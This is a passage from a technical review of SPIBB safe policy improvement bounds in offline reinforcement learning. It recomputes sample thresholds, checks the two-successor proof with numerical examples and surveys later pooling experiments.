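Now suppose that the intended, left, right and back cells have values of 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5. With γ = 0.95 and no immediate reward, the original model gives the move a value of

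0.95 × (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.717.

In the new model, x₃ is worth 0.67 × 0.7 + 0.33 × 0.5 = 0.633, and x₂ is worth 0.40 × 0.6 + 0.60 × 0.633 = 0.62. The move is then worth 0.95 × (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.62) = 0.717, the same as before.

If the discount of 0.95 also applied at the auxiliary states, the value would drop to 0.706 and would depend on the order in which the cells are listed. In reverse order, the intended cell would come after two auxiliary states and the value would be 0.653.

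The log changes in the same way. A logged move backwards becomes three records: from the starting cell to x₂, from x₂ to x₃, and from x₃ to the back cell. The 40 logged moves become 40 + 12 + 7 = 59 records. Wienhöft and colleagues stress that the 59 records contain no more information than the original 40 moves.

Multiplying the observed frequencies of the two-way choices also gives the original frequencies. For a move backwards, 12/40 × 7/12 × 3/7 = 3/40. With the cell values above, the move has an estimated value of 0.705 under both forms of the log. However, only 7 of the 40 moves reach the last choice, so its frequencies are the least reliable, which affects whether the proof holds.

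### The algorithm stays the same

Any policy for the original model also works in the new one, where it takes τ in every auxiliary state and has the same return. This holds for both the true MDP and the estimated one, so the measured improvement is also the same.

The auxiliary states appear only in the proof, so the user never has to build the new model. SPIBB counts pairs, estimates the MDP and computes the policy as before. The user only puts different numbers into the formula for ζ.

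Anyone who has already run SPIBB can therefore recalculate the guarantee without running it again. For a model with 100 states and a threshold of 1 million, with V_max = 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, the original theorem has a statistical term of 1.00. Wienhöft and colleagues' two bounds lower it to 0.46 and 0.40 for the same log and policy.

Engelen and colleagues use the same technique on models whose transition probabilities are formulas with unknown parameters. They add an intermediate state when two of an action's next states have the same formula, and route both through it, so that each outcome of the action has a different formula.

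### From 2^|S| to 4

The first of the two bounds still uses Weissman's inequality. If every state-action pair in a model has at most two next states, the factor 2^|S| inside the logarithm becomes 4, so 2|S||A|2^|S| becomes 8|S||A|.

A general model has to go through the construction first. Each of its |S||A| pairs may need up to |S| − 2 auxiliary states, for a total of at most |S| + |S||A|(|S| − 2) states. Wienhöft and colleagues round this up to |S|²|A|. Multiplying by |A| actions gives |S|²|A|² pairs, which is where the squares in the new bound come from:

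ζ = (4V_max/(1 − γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · log(8|S|²|A|²/δ) ) − [ ρ̂(π) − ρ̂(π_b) ].

Setting the measured improvement to zero and solving for the threshold gives

N∧ = 32V_max²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²) · log(8|S|²|A|²/δ).

(Engelen and colleagues leave out the square on ζ when they restate this formula. With ζ = 0.1, their version gives a threshold ten times too low.)

On the 25-cell grid, the number of pairs in the formula rises from 100 to 10,000, which adds 4.6 to the logarithm. Replacing 2^25 with 4 subtracts 15.9 from it. The logarithm therefore falls from 24.9 to 13.6, and the threshold for ζ = 0.1 falls from 32 million to 17 million.

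The count of 10,000 pairs is higher than necessary because it includes four actions for every auxiliary state, when each has only one. The grid needs at most 2,400 two-way choices, even if every move could end in any cell. Using that number would lower the threshold by another 1.8 million.

The factor of 4 is also larger than necessary, because it includes the empty set and the full set. Excluding them gives a factor of 2, which would save about 0.9 million samples per pair. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) show in *What Are the Odds?* that Weissman's bound then reduces to Hoeffding's inequality for a single probability.

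The new bound is smaller than the original when 2^|S| is greater than 4|S||A|. With four actions, this happens from 7 states on, where 2^7 = 128 and 4 × 7 × 4 = 112. At 6 states the two values are 64 and 96, so the original bound is still smaller. Even with 1,000 actions, the new bound is smaller from 16 states on. Wienhöft and colleagues note that the original is better only for models with few states and many actions, and a user can always take the smaller of the two.

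### Why not three or four next states?

Allowing more next states per pair would require fewer auxiliary states. If every choice can have up to k outcomes, a pair needs roughly |S|/(k − 1) auxiliary states, and the logarithm becomes

log( 2|S|²|A|² · 2^k / ((k − 1)δ) ).

The best number of outcomes, k, minimises 2^k/(k − 1). This ratio is 4 for both k = 2 and k = 3, then rises to 5.3 for k = 4 and 8 for k = 5, so two and three outcomes are equally good by this measure.

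A somewhat larger k would raise the threshold only slightly. In the setting with ζ = 0.1, going from two outcomes to four would add about 370,000 samples to a threshold of many millions. Ten outcomes would add 4.3 million.

Weissman's exact factor, 2^k − 2, breaks the tie. Dividing it by k − 1 gives 2 for k = 2 and 3 for k = 3, so two-way choices are slightly better. But Wienhöft and colleagues chose them because a choice with two outcomes has only one unknown probability, for which statisticians have more precise methods.

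### A Beta distribution for each choice

The second bound replaces Weissman's inequality with a Bayesian calculation. Let p be the unknown probability of the first outcome of a two-way choice, and suppose that all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely at the start. After k₁ observations of the first outcome and k₂ of the second, the probability density of p is proportional to

p^k₁ · (1 − p)^k₂.

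This is the Beta distribution with parameters k₁ + 1 and k₂ + 1. A credible interval is an interval that contains p with a chosen probability, given the data and the starting assumption.

The width of the interval depends on the number of observations and on how they split between the two outcomes. For a given number of observations, the interval is widest when the split is even. After four trips over the van's bridge, all of them open, the 90% credible interval for the probability of an open bridge runs from 0.55 to 0.99. After two open trips and two closed ones, it runs from 0.19 to 0.81.

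A threshold set in advance has to work for any counts, so Wienhöft and colleagues use this widest interval. With equal counts, the observed frequency of 1/2 is in the middle of the interval, so the true p is within half the width of it. The L1 error of a two-way choice is twice the error in p, so it is at most the full width. With unequal counts the interval is narrower, but the frequency is no longer in the middle, which the proof also has to cover.

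The failure probability has to cover every choice in the new model, so each one gets a share of δ_T = δ/(|S|²|A|²). Let q be the number that a Beta-distributed variable with both parameters equal to N∧/2 + 1 falls below with probability δ_T/2. Because this distribution is symmetric, the interval runs from q to 1 − q, and

ζ = (4V_max/(1 − γ)) · (1 − 2q) − [ ρ̂(π) − ρ̂(π_b) ].

Statistical software computes q with the inverse incomplete beta function. This version of the formula, with 1 − 2q, comes from the paper's summary of its bounds. The paper's Theorem 4 has 1 − q instead, which must be a misprint. q approaches 1/2 as the log grows, so with 1 − q the statistical term could never fall below 40 in the common setting. Engelen and colleagues use the version with 1 − 2q and call it the best bound known in 2025.

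No simple formula inverts this to give N∧ for a chosen ζ, but a binary search can find it. For 100 states and ζ = 0.1, the search can start between 0 and 21 million, the threshold from the Weissman-based bound. The midpoint, 10.5 million, gives a ζ of 0.123, which is too large, so the answer lies in the upper half. The next midpoint, 15.75 million, gives 0.1005, still slightly too large. About 25 steps find the exact threshold, which is about 15.9 million.

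For counts this large, the Beta distribution is almost exactly a normal distribution. The threshold is then very close to

N∧ = 16V_max²z²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²),

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ_T/2. At 100 states z is 4.98, which also gives 15.9 million.

About 1.8 million of the 5 million samples this saves compared with the Weissman-based bound come from smaller constants inside the logarithm, partly because the Beta calculation allocates no failure probability to estimating rewards. The other 3.3 million come from using the actual shape of the distribution instead of Hoeffding's looser bound.

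### What a credible interval promises

A 90% credible interval contains p with probability 90%, given the log and the prior, which is the starting assumption about p. A 90% confidence interval instead treats p as fixed and the log as random, and the method must produce an interval containing p for at least 90% of logs, whatever p is.

The two can disagree badly about rare events. Suppose the van's bridge is closed one morning in a hundred, so the true probability that it is open is 0.99. If the bridge is open on all three logged trips, the 90% credible interval runs from 0.47 to 0.987, just below the true value. Logs with closures give even lower intervals, so the 90% credible interval after three trips never contains the true value.

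This is consistent with the definition. If we drew many bridges at random, with every value of p equally likely, the intervals would be right for 90% of them. The errors would occur for bridges that are open 99% of the time, which would be rare in that collection. A user who knows that the bridge is usually open should start from a different prior.

Laroche and colleagues treat the log as fixed and the true MDP as uncertain when they interpret the guarantee, which fits a credible interval. The guarantee then depends on a prior that the user has to accept. Wienhöft and colleagues show that their result extends to other Beta priors. A prior acts like extra observations, and the uniform prior adds only two, so it hardly affects the interval's width after millions of samples.

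The construction slightly complicates the choice of prior. If all combinations of a grid move's four probabilities are equally likely, the prior for the first two-way choice is not uniform but a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 3. Its mean is 1/4 because the intended cell is one of four possibilities. Only the last choice, between two cells, has a uniform prior. The proof accounts for these differences.

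Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid credible intervals because they see no way to justify a prior for a general model. They recommend confidence intervals designed for two-way choices, such as the Clopper–Pearson interval from 1934. Its lower limit is the smallest p for which a result at least as high as the observed one is not too improbable, and its upper limit is the largest p for which a result at least as low is not too improbable. After three open trips, the 90% interval runs from 0.37 to 1. For the bridge with p = 0.99, the 90% interval contains the true value in 97% of logs.

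The Clopper–Pearson interval is also widest when both outcomes occur equally often, so the same binary search works. At 100 states and ζ = 0.1, replacing the credible interval with it would raise the threshold of 15.9 million by only about 1,600. With counts in the millions, a user can therefore avoid the prior with almost no increase in the threshold. At the thresholds of 5 to 20 used in practice, the two intervals differ much more.

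Meggendorfer and colleagues also measured how many samples such intervals save on a set of standard verification problems. Compared with Hoeffding's inequality, the Clopper–Pearson interval reduced the required samples by a factor of 1.20 to 1.44, with an average of 1.28. The advantage shrinks as the failure probability per choice gets smaller. The Beta bound's advantage over Hoeffding's inequality shrinks in the same way, from a factor of 1.25 at 25 states to 1.21 at 100 and 1.16 at 1,000.

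### The thresholds recomputed

The table gives the thresholds in millions of samples per state-action pair, for four actions, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and ζ = 0.1.

| States | Original SPIBB bound | Weissman bound with two successors | Beta bound with two successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.3 | 14.1 | 9.4 |
| 25 | 31.9 | 17.4 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 20.9 | 15.9 |
| 1,000 | 902 | 26.8 | 21.6 |
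| 1 million | 887,000 | 44.5 | 38.9 |

The original threshold grows in proportion to the number of states, while the new ones barely grow. Multiplying the number of states by ten adds 5.9 million samples per state-action pair to the new Weissman-based threshold, whatever the model's size.

The formulas in Wienhöft and colleagues' paper give a gain of a factor of 4.8 at 100 states for the Weissman-based bound and 6.3 for the Beta bound. The paper's description of the Weissman-based gain as "already a factor 10" at around a hundred states is therefore too high. The Weissman-based bound reaches a factor of 10 at about 250 states and the Beta bound at about 180. At 1,000 states, the factors are 34 for the Weissman-based bound and 42 for the Beta bound.

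ζ shrinks only by the square root of the factor by which the required samples shrink. At 100 states, the Weissman-based bound cuts the required samples by a factor of 4.8, so a user who keeps the same threshold gets a statistical term 2.2 times smaller.

The factor in front of the logarithm has not changed, so the new thresholds are still in the millions. Wienhöft and colleagues note that even a model with 100 states needs over 10 million samples per pair for a ζ of 0.1, which they call "infeasible in practice". Collecting 15.9 million samples for each of 400 pairs would take at least 6.4 billion logged steps. In 2026, Galesloot and colleagues still describe the number of samples needed for a tight guarantee as prohibitively large.

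The gain is modest on the grid because it has only 25 states. Suppose again that the improvement estimated from the log is the largest possible, 0.2 over a baseline return of 0.4. The table gives the threshold, in millions, at which the theorem guarantees each result.

| Certified result | Original SPIBB bound | Weissman bound with two successors | Beta bound with two successors |
|---|---|---|---|
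| Anything at all (ζ below 0.4) | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| No loss (ζ = 0) | 8.0 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Half of the possible gain (ζ = −0.1) | 31.9 | 17.4 | 12.5 |

The 2019 grid experiments could not reach any of these thresholds. At a threshold of 10, the statistical term falls from 179 to 132 with the Weissman-based bound and to 72 with the Beta bound, so the guarantee still does not rule out any level of performance.

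### Compared with knowing the branching factor

The main attraction of the two-successor construction is that it assumes nothing about which transitions are possible, but many users know something about this. In the 2016 formula, where nothing is bootstrapped, users who know that at most k next states are possible can replace 2^|S| with 2^k.

This direct approach has a smaller logarithm than the Weissman-based two-successor bound whenever 2^k is less than 4|S||A|. With 25 states and four actions, 4|S||A| is 400, so the direct approach is better for k up to 8. With four actions and 100 states, it is better for k up to 10, and with 1,000 states, up to 13. In many grids, games and queues, an action has far fewer possible outcomes than these limits.

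A user can also combine the two ideas. If each pair has at most k next states, the construction turns each pair into at most k − 1 two-way choices. An exact count of these choices replaces 2^k with 4(k − 1), which is no larger than 2^k when k ≥ 2. The next table compares the approaches on a model with 25 states, four actions and ζ = 0.1. Its entries are in millions of samples per pair and use the leading factor of 8 from 2016, since nothing is bootstrapped.

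| Known limit k | Direct bound with 2^k | Two-way choices with 4(k − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| 25 (no knowledge) | 8.0 | 3.9 |

The published Weissman-based bound gives 4.3 million in every row, because it always allows for transitions to all 25 states and counts unused actions in the auxiliary states. For a grid move with four outcomes, the construction barely improves on the direct bound, which has a simpler and more secure proof. The construction helps most when an action can lead to almost any state, or when the user doesn't know how many outcomes to expect.

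The comparison is less clear with bootstrapping, because the options in SPIBB's proof can end in many more than k states. It is still an open question whether the two-successor proof avoids this problem.

Other researchers often assume the user knows more than a limit on the number of outcomes. Galesloot and colleagues assume the user knows exactly which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. They use this knowledge to build intervals for individual transitions and to identify actions that are too dangerous. Their failure probability has to cover only the possible transitions, of which the grid has at most 400, instead of 2,500.

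Meggendorfer and colleagues explain how a user can sometimes learn the possible transitions from data, if the user knows a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability. Once the observed outcomes of an action account for so much of the probability that less than this bound is left, no other outcome is possible.

On the grid, the least likely outcome of a move has a probability of 5%. If a user knows that no possible outcome is rarer than this, about 240 samples of each pair are enough to see every outcome at least once, with 99% confidence for the whole grid. If the minimum is 1%, about 1,400 samples are needed. The user can then count the observed outcomes and use that number as k, which adds one percentage point to the failure probability. Finding the possible outcomes therefore takes hundreds or thousands of samples per pair, while estimating their probabilities accurately enough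 for the guarantee takes millions.

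## Does the two-successor proof support its bound?

At 1,000 states, the two-successor construction lowers SPIBB's threshold from 902 million samples per pair to 27 million. This reduction depends on Lemma 1 of Wienhöft and colleagues, which adapts the 2019 proof to models where every action has at most two next states. One step of the adapted proof does not follow, because it takes an error bound for a choice between two outcomes and applies it to options that can end in many more states. The final guarantee may still be true for the policy SPIBB returns, but it would need a different proof. This objection comes from working through the paper's appendix, not from a published critique.

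### Where the options end

In the 2019 proof, an option starts with a well-observed action and continues through bootstrapped actions until the policy may choose again. Wienhöft and colleagues classify τ, the only action in an auxiliary state, as always bootstrapped. This doesn't affect the policy, which has no choice there, but it changes where options end. An option that reaches the auxiliary state x₂ must continue until it reaches one of the original next states s₁, …, s_k. It therefore has up to k possible endings, or more if it also passes through bootstrapped actions in the original states.

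The proof then sets the option's ending probabilities equal to the one-step probabilities in the new model, which are p₁ for s₁ and 1 − p₁ for x₂. But under the proof's stopping rule, no option can end in x₂. The proof applies Weissman's bound for two outcomes and uses the resulting error limit in a lemma by Laroche and colleagues, which requires the limit to hold for the full distribution of each option's endings. Their error limit contains 2^|S| because an option might end in any state.

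The new proof bounds only the error in the first two-way choice. On the grid, a move reaches the intended, left, right and back cells with probabilities 0.75, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05. Suppose that 30 of 40 logged moves went as intended, 7 went left, 3 went right and none went back. The first choice, between the intended cell and the rest, has zero error because 30/40 is exactly 0.75. But the L1 error over all four cells is 0.15, which the proof does not bound.

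The Beta-based bound has the same gap, because its proof ends the same way. According to that proof, at most |S||A| pairs are not bootstrapped, which confirms that the auxiliary states belong inside the options. If the argument worked, it would prove a tighter bound than the paper claims, because only |S||A| choices would need an error limit and the logarithm could contain |S||A| instead of |S|²|A|².

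### A check with 100 successors

A numerical example shows that the missing step can fail. Suppose an action leads to 100 equally likely next states, and the log contains 1,000 samples of that action. Each next state then appears about ten times, give or take three. The model has 101 states and two actions, and δ is 0.1.

| Quantity | L1 error |
|---|---|
| Average error in such a log | 0.25 |
| Limit from the two-successor proof, Weissman version | 0.17 |
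| Limit from the two-successor proof, Beta version | 0.15 |
| Limit from Weissman's bound with 2^\|S\| | 0.40 |

The error varies little from log to log, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. It therefore exceeds the limit of 0.17 in nearly every log of this kind, although the proof allows this for at most one log in ten. More data doesn't help, because the error and the limits shrink in proportion to 1/√N.

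In models of this form, the average error exceeds the Weissman version of the limit when there are about 43 or more successors, and the Beta version when there are about 29 or more. The limit can fail with fewer successors when there are many state-action pairs, because it has to hold for all of them at once. For example, suppose there are 25 states and four actions, every action leads to all 25 states with equal probability, and every pair has the same large count. The average error is then below the limit, but by a normal approximation, the error for at least one of the 100 pairs exceeds it in more than three quarters of logs.

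The published limit is correct when options have few endings, because the direct bound with 2^k is already smaller. With 25 states and four actions, this holds for up to eight endings. An ordinary move on the grid has four outcomes, so the published limit covers it as long as no bootstrapped actions follow. Bootstrapped actions can push the number of endings above eight.

### Counting each auxiliary state separately

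One possible repair is to end the option at each auxiliary state and start a new one there. Every option would then have two possible endings. However, the proof would also have to require N∧ samples in every auxiliary state and add up the errors of all the two-way choices.

In the example with 100 successors, about 990 of the 1,000 samples reach the first auxiliary state and only about 20 reach the last. With a threshold of 1,000, almost all the auxiliary states have too little data. Bringing the last one up to the threshold takes about 50,000 samples of the original action, or k/2 times N∧, which is again proportional to the number of successors. For 100 states and ζ = 0.1, this factor would raise the two-successor threshold from 20.9 million to more than a billion, ten times the original SPIBB threshold.

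The factor 1/(1 − γ) in the 2019 proof is also valid only if every option includes a discounted step, but moves out of auxiliary states have no discount. Even a balanced tree for 100 successors has up to seven choices in a row, so a factor of 20 could become 140. The required count grows with the square of that factor.

A more careful calculation uses each auxiliary state's actual count and weights its error by the probability of reaching that state. The next table gives the results for a balanced tree with 128 equally likely successors and 1,280 samples, again ten per successor.

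| Layer of the tree | Two-way choices | Samples per choice | Average L1 error per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,280 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 2 | 640 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 4 | 320 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 8 | 160 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 32 | 40 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 64 | 20 | 0.18 |

Every move passes through one choice in each layer, so the layers' errors add up to about 0.56. The L1 error of the original 128-way move is 0.25, so splitting the move makes the bound worse. Each layer has √2 times the error of the one before it, and the total grows in proportion to √(k/N), as the original L1 error does. A chain of auxiliary states, as in the published construction, gives the same growth.

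No other arrangement of the tree avoids this. If a policy makes each next state worth either 1 or 0, a single two-way choice between the states worth 1 and those worth 0 is enough for that policy. But another policy may need a different split. A fixed tree contains only a few of the 2^k possible splits, and the others require adding up errors from several choices.

### What the authors wrote later

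The conference version of the paper by Wienhöft and colleagues states the same lemma and theorems but refers to the longer version for the proofs, so it adds no argument about where options end.

Two later papers, each sharing a lead author with the 2023 paper, accept the result. Engelen and colleagues, including Marnix Suilen, call the Beta-based bound the best currently known. Meggendorfer and colleagues, including Patrick Wienhöft, repeat that two successors per action minimise the number of samples needed, and cite the 2023 appendix for it. Their own guarantees do not depend on the lemma. They compute an interval for every transition probability and then solve a model containing all of these intervals, so the solver accounts for errors that build up over several steps.

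Parts of their paper even support the objection. With two successors, one probability determines the other, and they see no immediate way to extend this shortcut to more successors. With three, knowing two probabilities to within c gives the third only to within 2c. Errors accumulate similarly in a chain of auxiliary states.

They also study "macro steps", which cross a whole region of the model and stop only on leaving it, much as an option crosses the auxiliary states. They say that each macro step requires estimating the distribution over all its exits. By that rule, an option that crosses the auxiliary states of a 100-way move requires estimating a distribution over 100 exits, not two.

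One of their techniques for saving samples is to merge a state into its predecessor when only one transition leads to it. Every auxiliary state has only one incoming transition, so the technique would undo the two-successor construction. On standard verification problems, merging such states reduced the required samples by a factor of 1.23 on average and 2.01 at best. These experiments measured the samples needed to estimate individual probabilities, not the loss of a policy, so they don't refute the 2023 theorem. But they do show that splitting an action into smaller choices doesn't automatically save samples.

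Suilen's doctoral thesis, *Robust and Reliable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2025), uses the same construction and auxiliary states. It also has a SPIBB theorem for tasks where the policy sees only part of the state. The logarithm in that theorem contains 2^|Z|, where |Z| is the number of possible observations after one action. The theorem appears to need the same additional argument, because an option that passes through bootstrapped actions can end after several observations, and so in more than |Z| different histories.

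### What may still be true

The lemma's proof argues that a small L1 error implies a small error in the estimated return of every policy, and derives the guarantee for SPIBB's policy from that. The example with 100 successors shows that the L1 error is not always small. The claims about returns and SPIBB's policy need separate checks, because an estimated return can be accurate even when the estimated transition probabilities are not.

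In one example, a van goes from its depot to one of 100 equally likely districts, where the policy can earn either 1 or 0. The log contains 1,000 departures from the depot, and enough trips from elsewhere that every choice in every district is well observed. A policy that earns 1 only in the districts reached more than the expected 10 times in those departures has an estimated return that is too high. The excess is half the L1 error in the estimated district probabilities, multiplied by the discount factor, or about 0.12.

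An error of 0.12 is still far below what the lemma allows. With γ = 0.95 and V_max = 1, its limit on the error in any policy's return is 40 × 0.17, or about 6.9. The bound holds here despite the mistake in the L1 step because the proof greatly overestimates how much return is lost to transition errors.

With enough districts, the lemma's limit fails too. The error of the fitted policy grows with the square root of the number of districts, while the limit grows only with the square root of a logarithm. The error passes the limit at about 730,000 districts, or at about 166,000 if the policy loses 1 in the districts where it previously earned 0. With γ = 0.5, the 730,000 drops to about 21,000. Few real actions have so many possible outcomes, but a theorem for all MDPs has to cover those that do. The claim that every policy has a small return error is therefore false in general.

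SPIBB would not return the fitted policy. With enough data in every district, SPIBB would earn 1 everywhere. All the districts would then have the same value, so errors in their frequencies would cancel completely.

The count threshold can still link values to frequencies, as in the earlier example with an eastern and a western district. With k such districts, the ones that came up too often are again the most likely to reach the threshold, so the estimated return is too high.

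But this error levels off as the number of districts grows. For the threshold to separate frequent districts from rare ones, each district needs about 2N∧ trips. If all trips come from the depot, the log then contains about 2kN∧ departures, and their L1 error is about 0.56/√N∧ for any large k. If each district's trips split evenly between its roads, the error in the estimated return is at most about a quarter of that, or 0.14/√N∧.

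This example is some evidence that the final guarantee could hold for SPIBB's own policy, but it is not a proof. In other models, the van might return to the depot many times, or the same data might affect both the values and the set of bootstrapped pairs in more complicated ways.

The lemma's proof needs one inequality for the new policy and one for the baseline. The baseline inequality is easier to repair. The baseline's true values do not depend on the log, so a bound on the average of those values can replace the L1 bound, provided the options are also fixed in advance. The inequality for the new policy still lacks an argument.

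The published two-successor thresholds may be high enough for small models anyway. Without the disputed factor of 2, the original proof would need only a quarter of its threshold and no auxiliary states. With four actions and δ = 0.1, that quarter is below the Weissman-based two-successor threshold for models with up to 79 states, and below the Beta-based one for models with up to 52. On the 25-state grid, where the case for dropping the factor is good, the quarter is 8.0 million, compared with 17.4 million for the Weissman-based threshold and 12.5 million for the Beta-based one.

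This does not fix the result for large models, where the construction seemed to help most. At 1,000 states, a quarter of the original threshold is still 225 million, about eight times the Weissman-based two-successor figure. Until someone proves the missing inequality, a user who wants a proven guarantee has to calculate ζ with the original formula.

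## 2023 to 2026: lower thresholds and pooled counts in experiments

A user whose log is too short to meet the threshold can lower the threshold or raise the counts. In their 2023 experiments, Wienhöft and colleagues lowered the threshold, using their new formulas to decide how far. Engelen and colleagues raised the counts in 2025 by pooling observations from state-action pairs known to behave alike. In 2026, Galesloot and colleagues used a very low threshold and banned dangerous actions. All three groups got better policies from less data, but in simulators and at thresholds far too low for a useful guarantee.

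### Three thresholds with the same ζ

The 2023 experiments use the 25-cell grid (Gridworld), the 25-state boat task Wet Chicken, and Resource Gathering, a 376-state game in which a player collects gold and gems while avoiding enemies. For each task, Wienhöft and colleagues picked three thresholds by hand and calculated the ζ for each with the original SPIBB formula. They then found the smaller thresholds that give the same ζ under their two new formulas, and ran SPIBB with those as well. They scored 1,000 runs per dataset size by the mean return and the 10% and 1% CVaR.

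For the Weissman-based formula, the threshold changes in proportion to the logarithm, because V_max, γ and the leading constants are the same in both formulas and cancel. With 25 states, four actions and δ = 0.1, the logarithm falls from 24.9 to 13.6, or to 55% of its old value. A threshold of 20 becomes 20 × 0.545 = 10.9, which rounds up to 11, and a threshold of 100 becomes 55. The measured improvement also cancels if it is the same at both thresholds. If it differs, it is larger at the lower threshold, which only makes ζ smaller.

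| Task | Original thresholds | Weissman bound with two successors | Beta bound with two successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 100, 200, 400 | 55, 110, 219 | 27, 67, 146 |
| Wet Chicken | 60, 120, 180 | 34, 67, 101 | 10, 36, 61 |
| Resource Gathering | 600, 800, 1,000 | 43, 57, 71 | 12, 25, 37 |

The thresholds fall furthest in Resource Gathering because the original formula contains 2^376 there.

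Lower thresholds let policies start improving with less data on all three tasks. On the grid, SPIBB with the Beta-based threshold started to beat the baseline with about half as much data as with the original threshold. Across the three tasks, the data needed fell roughly in proportion to the threshold. This is expected, because a pair that makes up one logged step in a thousand reaches a count of 100 after about 100,000 steps and a count of 27 after about 27,000. SPIBB with the lower thresholds also remained more reliable than plain optimisation.

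Resource Gathering is weak evidence for faster improvement. If its baseline really takes each non-optimal action only once in 100,000 times, and γ is 0.95, the baseline's return falls short of the best possible return by at most 0.1% of the full range of returns. That leaves almost no room for improvement, so the task mostly tests whether a low threshold does harm.

### What the comparison leaves untested

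SPIBB produces the same policies whether the user derives a threshold of 55 from the new formula or chooses it by hand. The new experiments therefore compare a high threshold with two lower ones, as the 2019 heatmaps already did for a wider range. The new experiments are useful evidence that thresholds of 27 to 146 are safe on this grid, where earlier tests had found 10 or 20 to be safe too.

They can't confirm the new bounds, because at thresholds this low the shared ζ would permit even the worst possible policy.

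The Beta-based conversion can reduce the thresholds that practitioners use to 0. Its error limit is the width of an interval for a probability, which can never exceed 1, while the original limit on the L1 error is above 1 on the grid for every threshold below 50. At a threshold of 20, the original limit is 1.58, and the Beta-based formula gives a smaller value even with no data. The smallest threshold with the same ζ is then 0, which is plain optimisation. This doesn't violate the formula, since both values of ζ permit any loss, but a user who applied the 2023 procedure to a threshold of 20 would have no protection. The published tests start at 60 and 100, where this doesn't happen.

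A real test of the bound would need a task with a short horizon. With γ = 0.5, V_max = 1 and ζ = 0.1, the Weissman-based threshold for 25 states and four actions is about 174,000 samples per state-action pair. A simulator can easily generate the total of about 17 million. The test would also need actions with dozens of possible outcomes, because the doubtful step in the two-successor proof concerns such actions, and a move on the grid has only four possible outcomes.

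### Counting each feature separately

The other approach keeps the threshold and finds more samples for each state-action pair. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments* (Simão and Spaan, 2019) applies an early version to states with several features, such as the temperatures of three rooms. If the first room shares a wall only with the second, its next temperature doesn't depend on the third room. Every logged step with the same temperatures in the first two rooms then counts as a sample for the first room, whatever the third room's temperature.

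Their required count depends on how many values a feature can take instead of on the number of states, although it also grows with the square of the number of features. With three rooms, ten temperature levels per room (1,000 states) and four actions, the required count falls by a factor of about 4.4 from the 2017 SPIBB formula for the same limit on the L1 error. The gain from pooling is uneven, because the method treats a state-action pair as well observed only if all of its features are. If the rooms are in a row, the middle one depends on all three temperatures, so its samples can't be pooled across states.

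Simão and Spaan still chose their thresholds by searching in a simulator for the lowest safe values. In Taxi, a 500-state task in which an agent picks up and delivers a passenger, they used 10 for ordinary SPIBB and 20 for the factored version. Despite its higher threshold, the factored version improved on the baseline with 20 logged runs, while ordinary SPIBB needed 50. With 50 runs, the mean returns were −5.9 for the factored version, −24.4 for ordinary SPIBB and −25.9 for the baseline.

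Pooling also helps when the baseline always takes the same action in a given state. The other actions have a count of zero in that state, so ordinary SPIBB can never choose them. In a task of keeping a network of eight machines running, only the factored methods improved on such a baseline. These methods require the user to know in advance which features affect which.

### One slip probability for a whole grid

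Engelen and colleagues pool samples across state-action pairs that share the same unknown probabilities. The user labels each transition with a formula, such as p or 1 − p, without knowing the value of p. If two pairs have the same set of labels, the method adds their counts and uses the sums to estimate the probabilities and check the threshold.

In their version of the grid, a move goes in the intended direction with probability p and in each of the other three directions with probability (1 − p)/3. The same p applies everywhere. Suppose the log contains 1,000 moves from cells that aren't next to a wall, and 760 of them went as intended. The pooled estimate of p is 0.76, and the estimated probability of each other direction is 0.08.

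If the baseline made a move only twice, both times with the intended result, the pair's estimate of p without pooling is 1, and SPIBB with a threshold of 200 would copy the baseline for that pair. With pooling, the pair has a count of 1,000 and an estimate of 0.76, with a standard error of about 0.014. If the log covered 100 such pairs evenly, ordinary SPIBB would need 20,000 moves before every pair reached 200, and the pooled version would need 200 moves. The reduction is larger for rare pairs. Without pooling, a pair that makes up one move in 10,000 would need a log of about two million moves to reach 200.

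The method pools two pairs only if all of their labels match, because sharing estimates between pairs with only one label in common can produce invalid probabilities. Suppose one action has outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p, while another has outcomes with probabilities p, q and 1 − p − q. If p is estimated as 1 from the first action's log, but the second action's log contains all three outcomes, copying p = 1 across would make the second action's probabilities add up to more than 1.

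### Results on five tasks

Engelen and colleagues tested pooling, and a separate method for removing actions, on five tasks. They used a threshold of 200 on every task, also tested 1,000 on rock-paper-scissors, and repeated each experiment with 1,024 random seeds.

| Task | States | Actions | Unknown parameters | What reduced the data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 25 | 4 | 1 | pooling |
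| Resource Gathering | 376 | 4 | 1 | pooling |
| Pac-Man | 498 | 5 | 0 | removing actions |
| Taxi | 501 | 6 | 300 | both |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 1,321 | 3 | 9 | pooling |

Pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 in Gridworld and rock-paper-scissors. One would expect the largest gains in these tasks because many state-action pairs share few unknowns. Gridworld has 100 state-action pairs and a single unknown probability. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent's choice depends only on the player's previous move, so nearly 4,000 pairs share three distributions. In Resource Gathering, the shared parameter is the probability that an enemy attacks.

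In experiments by Engelen and colleagues on Taxi, Resource Gathering and rock-paper-scissors, some seeds gave policies worse than the baseline, and the losses were more severe with pooling. This contradicts their claim that the pooled version is guaranteed to perform at least as well as ordinary SPIBB. With pooling, a misleading estimate affects every state-action pair that shares it, while ordinary SPIBB would still copy the baseline in most of them.

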